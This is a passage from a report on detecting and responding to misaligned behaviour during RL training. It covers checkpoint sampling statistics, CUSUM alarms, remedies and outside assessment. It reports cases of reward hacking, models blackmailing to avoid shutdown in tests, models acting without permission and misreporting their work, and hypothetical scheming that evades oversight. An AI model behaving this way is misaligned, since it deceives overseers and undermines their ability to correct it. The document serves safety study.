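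A team can instead use two-stage sampling again, checking each initial flag with new rollouts from the same checkpoint. The table compares this with a single test, assuming a normal rate of 0.02% for every behavior. The confirmation step uses 20,000 new rollouts and confirms a flag if it finds at least 11 cases of the behavior.

| Rule | False alarms expected in 1,000 tests | Chance of catching a rate of 0.08% at one checkpoint |
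|---|---|---|
| Six or more cases, no correction | 17 | 81% |
| Ten or more cases (Bonferroni) | 0.05 | 28% |
| Six or more cases, then confirmation | 0.05 | 75% |

Confirmation produces as few false alarms as Bonferroni but is much more likely to catch the rise. If all 20 behaviors use the same rollouts, about 14 of the 50 checkpoints will need a confirmation sample when nothing is changing, which adds 284,000 rollouts. Spreading those rollouts evenly across all the checkpoints and using Bonferroni would catch the rise only about half the time. The new rollouts should use new prompts of the same kind, since reusing the old prompts could repeat an error specific to them.

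Waiting for a second alarm at the next checkpoint is a poor way to confirm the first because it uses up lead time. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) describes a similar rule within single responses, which required 1, 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row for an alarm. Requiring more tokens suppressed isolated flags and allowed a lower threshold, but the first alarm came no earlier.

Running many CUSUMs also requires a stricter threshold. With 20 charts and 50 checkpoints, raising the threshold from 5 to 8 cuts false alarms from about 1.2 per run to about 0.04. The stricter threshold adds little delay if the behavior grows quickly. When the odds double at every checkpoint, the rise from six expected cases to ten takes about 0.7 checkpoints, so even a Bonferroni correction delays the alarm by less than one checkpoint.

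### How early an alarm can come

If the odds double at each checkpoint, a behavior at 1% takes about 6.6 more checkpoints (log₂ 99) to become dominant. From 0.1%, it takes about 10. With ten times as many rollouts, a team can detect a rate about a tenth as high, which gives it another 3.3 checkpoints of warning.

Lead time also depends on how fast the behavior grows and how far apart the checkpoints are. The table below gives lead times in training steps. It rests on these assumptions:

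- The alarm sounds at the first checkpoint where the true rate gives at least ten expected cases. A rule that requires six cases would catch such a rate 93% of the time.
- The behavior's starting rate is too low to matter, the rollouts are independent, and people remove all the judge's false positives without missing any cases.
- The rate can reach the alarm level just before a checkpoint or just after one, so each cell gives a range as wide as the checkpoint spacing.
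- Sampling and judging take no training time.
- "Doubling" means that the odds double at a constant pace. "Creeping" means plain policy-gradient growth at the speed of the earlier example, in which 1,000 steps remain when the rate is 0.01%.

| Rollouts per checkpoint (rate at alarm) | Doubling every 100 steps, checkpoint every 50 | Doubling every 100 steps, checkpoint every 200 | Doubling every 20 steps, checkpoint every 50 | Doubling every 20 steps, checkpoint every 200 | Creeping, checkpoint every 50 |
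|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 613 to 663 | 463 to 663 | 83 to 133 | −67 to 133 | −39 to 11 |
| 10,000 (0.1%) | 946 to 996 | 796 to 996 | 149 to 199 | −1 to 199 | 51 to 101 |
| 100,000 (0.01%) | 1,279 to 1,329 | 1,129 to 1,329 | 216 to 266 | 66 to 266 | 950 to 1,000 |

A negative number means that the behavior is already dominant when the alarm sounds.

If the rate of misaligned behavior doubles steadily, each tenfold increase in rollouts per checkpoint adds the same number of steps to the lead time. If the rate creeps up instead, a tenfold increase multiplies the lead time by about ten, and a team with only 1,000 rollouts per checkpoint would get almost no warning.

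The best way to divide a fixed number of rollouts among checkpoints depends on how fast the behavior grows. Suppose a team can run either 10,000 rollouts every 200 steps or 2,500 every 50 steps. If the odds of the behavior double every 20 steps, the more frequent checkpoints raise the average lead time from 99 steps to 134. If the odds double every 100 steps, the more frequent checkpoints reduce it from 896 steps to 771, although a trend fit or a CUSUM would recover part of this loss by combining data from neighboring checkpoints.

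Reusing prompts reduces the lead time. If 10,000 rollouts on 100 prompts provide only as much information as 1,700 independent ones, as in the earlier example, the alarm comes about 2.6 doublings later. A judge with uncorrected false positives can delay it even more.

If a behavior is absent at one checkpoint and dominant at the next, no number of samples from the earlier checkpoint will reveal it in advance. If it rose quickly rather than all at once, as Prime Intellect's planted word did, more frequent checkpoints or, in RL, the stored rollouts can help catch the rise.

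A team may not be able to tell from the counts alone which kind of growth is under way. Steady exponential growth and creeping growth fit the six counts in the example almost equally well. If the log-odds keep rising at the fitted speed, cheating will become dominant about 12 checkpoints after the sixth, with a range of roughly 8 to 23. Under creeping growth, the best estimate is less than one checkpoint after the sixth, and the upper limit is about two. A team that sees such counts during RL should therefore not rely on the longer forecast.

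### Published tests of such alarms

The lead-time table is only a calculation, and no published study appears to have tested such an alarm on counts of misaligned behavior from successive checkpoints. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for this kind of monitoring, mainly for models already in use. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) describes applying CUSUMs to a series of training checkpoints, but to detect changes in a model's sensitivity to grammar, not misaligned behavior.

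The closest test is Wang's, which used CUSUMs to detect damage to Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, during fine-tuning. For each of three random seeds, Wang trained the model normally for 300 steps and then continued from that checkpoint in four ways. One continuation was healthy. Of the other three, one used a learning rate 15 times too high, one repeated the same eight examples, and one switched to mathematics problems at a high learning rate. Every 10 steps, Wang computed five statistics of the model's activations and ran two CUSUMs on each, one for increases and one for decreases. Wang set each seed's thresholds using only the healthy runs from the other two seeds, and fixed the procedure before looking at any damaged run.

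The CUSUM alarm caught all nine damaged runs within 10 to 60 steps. But simply checking how well the model predicted ordinary text it had not trained on was at least as fast in eight of those runs, and one 10-step interval slower in the ninth. The CUSUMs also raised false alarms in all three healthy runs, after 60, 460 and 450 steps.

The false alarms occurred mainly because healthy runs differed from one another by more than the noise within each run. Measuring each run from its own starting point removed one of the three false alarms, but Wang tried this only after seeing the results. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 5% across ten CUSUMs, each can have a rate of at most 0.5%. Two healthy runs can't verify a rate that low, since the observed rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Wang simulated 12 independent statistics, using thresholds that gave no false alarms on two healthy series. On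 new healthy data, at least one statistic raised a false alarm 98.5% of the time.

These results concern damage to a model's general abilities that began abruptly at a known step. A slow rise in cheating could be easier or harder to detect. Developers would still face the problem of setting thresholds from a few healthy runs, and a developer training a large model may have no healthy runs that used the same recipe.

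The seven-trait monitor targets misalignment, and its lead time averages 0.4 steps but varies. For models trained on risky financial advice, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* reports average lead times of 10 steps for Llama, 3.3 for Qwen, and zero for Mistral and Gemma. With a checkpoint every 10 steps and three runs per model, Llama's average equals a one-checkpoint lead in every run, and Qwen's equals a one-checkpoint lead in one of the three runs.

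## Acting on an alarm and checking that the danger has passed

In the cheating example, the alarm goes off at the fifth checkpoint, where people have confirmed nine cases in 10,000 rollouts. The team then has to check that the rise is real, find what in the training causes it and choose a remedy. After applying the remedy, the team has to measure the cheating rate again on prompts not used in the remedy, because a model can stop cheating on the prompts used to fix it and still cheat on others.

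### Confirming the alarm

The team draws a second sample from the same checkpoint, using new prompts. This sample exposes false alarms and gives a fairer baseline for judging the repair. Suppose the true rate is 0.05%, so that 10,000 rollouts contain five cases on average, but the first sample happened to contain nine. A repair that changed nothing would seem to cut the count from nine to about five. The second sample has much less of this bias, so the team should compare the repaired model with it.

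Someone should also read every confirmed case in full, partly to see what the cases have in common. Suppose the test prompts come in equal numbers from ten training environments, and seven of the nine cases come from one of them. If cases were spread randomly across the environments, seven or more would come from the same environment in about 3 of 100,000 samples of nine cases.

Whether to pause training in the meantime depends on what the model can do while it trains. If it writes programs in a sealed environment, the team loses only computing time by continuing, since it can go back to a saved checkpoint. A model with tools or network access could do harm during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes monitoring and a pause rule for such models. Classifiers check the activations at every sampled token and pass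 suspicious cases to automated investigators. If an alert suggests that the model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

A slow rise in cheating rarely requires such speed, but a team can adopt the same default by setting a training step at which the run will stop unless the team has used the confirmation sample to clear it.

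### Finding the cause

If two nearby checkpoints behave differently, the team can narrow its search for the cause to the training between them. Apollo Research suggests that developers and outside assessors start working together on such a pair. For a rare behavior, the checkpoints have to be far enough apart for the difference to be clear. The rise from four to nine cases between the fourth and fifth checkpoints could be chance, so the team would need to search further back in training.

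The team can test whether particular data caused the rise by returning to a checkpoint from before it and training twice, once with that data and once without. In RL, each version needs several runs with different random seeds, because the step at which the model first cheats varies by chance. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) includes guidelines for investigating misalignment. They call for targeted experiments of this kind or resampling, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

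Such experiments work best when one dataset or environment causes the growth. If 200 environments contribute equally, removing ten slows the growth by only about 5%, which the team would probably not notice. After talking with developers' staff, Apollo Research has the impression that the staff expect nearly all current failures to have fairly local causes, such as bad fine-tuning examples or a broken reward model. Apollo worries that teams are under pressure to reach this conclusion, and wants outsiders to check it.

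Some evidence supports the local view. The two hacks that spread through OpenAI's training environments in the 2025 study came from specific bugs. Xiao and Aranguri cut harmful compliance by more than half by removing the preference pairs they had identified, which suggests that a limited part of the data caused much of it.

Anthropic reached a different conclusion when it investigated why its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: the training meant to make the model helpful and harmless had encouraged the behavior by mistake, the model had generalized badly from other training, or the safety training had left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chats without tools, while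 the tests let the model act through tools. Better safety data reduced the behavior, and RL reduced it further, which would be surprising if RL were the source. On this account, Anthropic had to add missing training rather than delete a faulty dataset.

### Choosing a response

| Response | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the environment | Staff time | The habit may persist at a low rate |
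| Return to an earlier checkpoint | All training since then | The behavior grows back if its cause remains |
| Stop early | Whatever the model has not yet learned | The misbehavior may come before the skill |
| Train again at a lower learning rate | A new run | Some misalignment may remain |
| Add corrective training | New data and new tests | The model may improve only on the test |

Repairing the environment is usually the first choice because it removes the reward for cheating. In the earlier example, a cheat earns nothing after the repair and an honest attempt still earns 0.6 points on average, so Δ, the reward advantage of cheating, falls from 2.4 to −0.6. In the logistic model, the log-odds then fall a quarter as fast as they rose, so a rate that had doubled every 100 steps would halve every 400.

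Under the plain policy gradient, a rare behavior declines even more slowly. If the model cheats in one rollout in 1,000, training rarely samples a failed cheat that it can discourage. On problems that the model never solves honestly, cheating and honest work both get zero reward, so the reward does nothing to reduce cheating. Repairing the environment early can therefore stop cheating from growing but leave it at a low rate, which could rise again in another environment with the same flaw.

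Penalties would speed up the decline. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines recommend adjusting graders to penalize attempts to exploit the environment. A penalty of 3 points would change Δ from −0.6 to −3.6. But cheating that the grader misses would still earn the full reward, so training would favor the kinds of cheating that are hardest to detect.

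#### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Returning to an earlier checkpoint undoes all the training since then, including any causes of the behavior that nobody has identified. How far back to go depends on how the behavior grew. If the odds doubled every 100 steps, going back 300 steps cuts a low rate to about an eighth, but the rate climbs back within 300 steps unless the team has also removed the cause. In the earlier example of plain policy-gradient growth, going back from a rate of 1% to 0.1% discards 90 steps of training, while going back to 0.02% discards nearly 500.

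If the misaligned model has generated data for another model or graded that model's answers, restoring an earlier checkpoint does not undo that influence. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, another Chinese report, mentions a guideline that developers should be able to identify every such use of a misaligned model and reverse its effects where necessary.

OpenAI discarded much more than a few hundred steps when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and acted without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to keep the pretrained base model and redo the RL training.

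#### Stopping early

If the model has already learned most of what the team wanted, they can keep an earlier checkpoint. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the desired skill was writing insecure code, a stand-in for any narrow task. The table lists the last checkpoint without significant misalignment for each of the seven runs that eventually became misaligned.

| Model | Share of the task learned | Last safe step, out of 40 |
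|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 75.1% | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 87.2% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 93.3% | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 96.6% | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 98.5% | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 100% | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 100% | 32 |

The last safe step ranges from 8 to 36 across runs and differs by a factor of two between the two Qwen3-235B runs. A team therefore can't reuse the stopping point from an earlier run and has to test the checkpoints of each new run.

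Early stopping fails when the model learns the task and the misbehavior together, as in the medical runs described earlier. Even with insecure code, one run became less truthful after learning 5.9% of the task, and another before learning any of it. Truthfulness and general alignment also need separate tests, since only 5 of the 15 affected runs got worse on both.

An early checkpoint may also be less safe than it looks on ordinary prompts. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version, but the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as a copy trained on secure code.

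The researchers had no access to GPT-4o's checkpoints, so they reduced the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. This preserved 97.7% of the model's task performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment. They tried only this one setting, so a search might find a better one.

A team can test a repair on a smaller scale before risking a large run. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused RL training on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run remained on hold while it tested behavior and safeguards in smaller-scale training. But a trial on a smaller model may miss the problem. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the only open models that became misaligned with both random seeds had more than 200 billion parameters.

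### When a repair improves only the test

Corrective training, which adds examples of good behavior, is the natural choice when the misbehavior comes from a gap in the training data, but its success is easy to misjudge if the examples resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues measured this with Claude Sonnet 4 on three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

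| Corrective training | Amount, in tokens | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with responses that avoid the bad action | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that also explain the model's values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Chats in which the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

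The last two kinds of training gave equally good test results. But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. The advice data, which differed much more from the tests, gave the best overall result on an older version of those audits. The experiment shows that a repair can make a test less useful for detecting misalignment without removing most of the misalignment.

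Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows a similar pattern. Anthropic trained it on the test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because those models also differ from Sonnet 4.5 in other ways.

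A held-out test should use different situations, not just new wording. If the corrective examples show a model refusing to delete a failing test, the team could check whether the model still invents search results or reports unfinished work as complete. The team should also rerun the original prompts, because if the model still misbehaves on those, the repair hasn't worked.

Checking that a repair worked also takes large samples. Showing that it halved a rate of 0.09% takes about 52,000 independent rollouts before the repair and as many after it. Even if none of 10,000 rollouts shows the misaligned behavior, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%. Sampling also has to continue at later checkpoints, because a rate that low can grow again.

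#### What repeated repair selects for

A test can become less informative even if developers never train on it directly. Apollo Research argues that repeatedly noticing a problem, changing the training and checking again is itself an optimization process. Developers keep a change if the alarm doesn't go off afterward, whether the change removed the tendency or only its visible signs.

Suppose each repair removes a tendency 60% of the time and fails visibly 30% of the time. In the other 10%, the model learns to avoid the behavior only on the test. If the team repeats the repair after every visible failure until the alarm stops, the tendency will still be present in one in seven cases. After ten independent alarms handled this way in one run, there is a 79% chance that at least one tendency remains hidden.

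These numbers are invented, and the true share of repairs that conceal the problem is unknown. It is probably lower when the team fixes a cause confirmed by experiment than when it adds data until the score improves. A held-out test can catch some hidden tendencies, but it becomes part of the cycle once the team uses its results to choose the next repair. The team then needs another test that it hasn't used to choose repairs, along with a record of how many repairs it tried.

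### Outside assessments of training runs

In July 2026, Apollo Research proposed that outsiders should routinely assess whole training runs, mainly to look for scheming. It defines scheming as a model covertly pursuing misaligned goals and deliberately hiding its intentions or abilities from its developers. A test of the final model would miss scheming only if the model chose well when to scheme and its reasoning was too opaque to show what it would do in other situations. Apollo argues that both conditions are more likely at the end of training than in the middle.

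In the scenario that Apollo considers most plausible, a model acquires its own goals during RL on long tasks. On some tasks, pursuing those goals would reduce its reward, so it behaves as the developers want in order to get through training, and training reinforces this strategy. Early on, while it still had to reason through the strategy in writing, it would sometimes misjudge when it was being watched. Each time the developers penalized it for a visible mistake, it would learn more about their oversight. The final model would be more cautious, and testers would find it harder to convince it that nobody was watching.

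The evidence for this account is indirect. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic already reason about their graders, apparently more as training proceeds. In one set of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 wrote less often than GPT-5.5 about being tested. It may have recognized the tests too easily to need written reasoning, or it may have recognized them less often. The researcher who argues for this account is "very uncertain" that scheming would be much easier to detect during training, but thinks it more likely than not that scheming would be detectable at some point in training and much harder to detect at the end.

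Apollo distinguishes three kinds of assessment:

| Assessment | What outsiders need | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Raw reasoning traces from intermediate checkpoints, and preferably direct access to query the checkpoints | Whether a tendency appeared and later disappeared |
| Data inspections | Fine-tuning data, RL environments, reward models and stored rollouts, with the settings needed to interpret them | Whether training rewarded scheming, and where |
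| Process reviews | The developer's record of what it noticed during training and how it responded, possibly with parts removed | How much repeated repair shaped the final model |

In the simplest version of a checkpoint test, the developer runs the outsiders' tests itself and returns the rollouts. Apollo thinks developers could start doing this immediately. Giving the outsiders direct access to the checkpoint would let them follow up on surprising results. Neither version would show what happened on the real training tasks, so Apollo also wants data inspections.

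Inspections expose more trade secrets. The developer can keep large datasets on its own computers and limit how much the assessors can copy. A short secret, such as a detail of the training algorithm, is harder to protect once an assessor has read it, and usually requires a confidentiality agreement. The two sides could begin with an old training run, or the developer could apply the assessors' grading prompts to its data and return only the scores.

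Apollo argues that outsiders are needed because developers mostly look for faults that hurt the product, and a model that hides its goals may have no such faults. Outsiders could also vouch for findings based on data that the developer can't publish. Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has a stake in the proposal. It admits that nobody yet knows how to test properly for scheming, since no clear case has emerged in ordinary training. It also accepts that testing the final model is enough for behaviors that are easy to provoke. If tools for examining a model's internals became reliable enough to detect scheming directly, this argument for assessing the whole training run would no longer hold.

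### What developers have committed to

OpenAI said in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, during training. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

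Under this process, after the training team has written its safety case, another employee would write a dissent identifying holes in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and each could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run would pause automatically. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings.

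Under the guidelines, as reported by The Indian Express, developers should track whether models recognize tests and should set thresholds that block a training run from continuing. They should also hide reasoning traces from automated graders. The guidelines cover only RL training, so use of a model inside the company or by customers needs separate rules.

thezvi welcomes the guidelines but wants an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. This matters for a monitoring series because a better sandbox can reduce the number of successful attacks without making the model any less inclined to attempt them.

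By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. OpenAI also says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release, and that it tests its models' monitorability during training.

Anthropic has assessed alignment during training since the Claude 4 family. Kutasov and colleagues list the blackmail problem among the issues that the Claude 4 assessment found. The finished Claude Sonnet 4 still misbehaved in 22% of rollouts on the three tests described above, so finding a problem during training did not ensure that Anthropic had solved it by the end. Apollo Research notes that Anthropic's 2026 alignment risk update for Mythos uses the term "training monitoring" for part of what an outside assessment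 would cover.

Developers also publish reports of individual incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a new framework under which any OpenAI employee can flag misalignment for investigation and ask for public disclosure. In one of the first six reports, an unreleased model rewrote the summaries it used to continue its own work. OpenAI found 27 instances of this. OpenAI warns that the reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. To compare checkpoints, outsiders would need to know how many rollouts OpenAI searched and when in training each case occurred.
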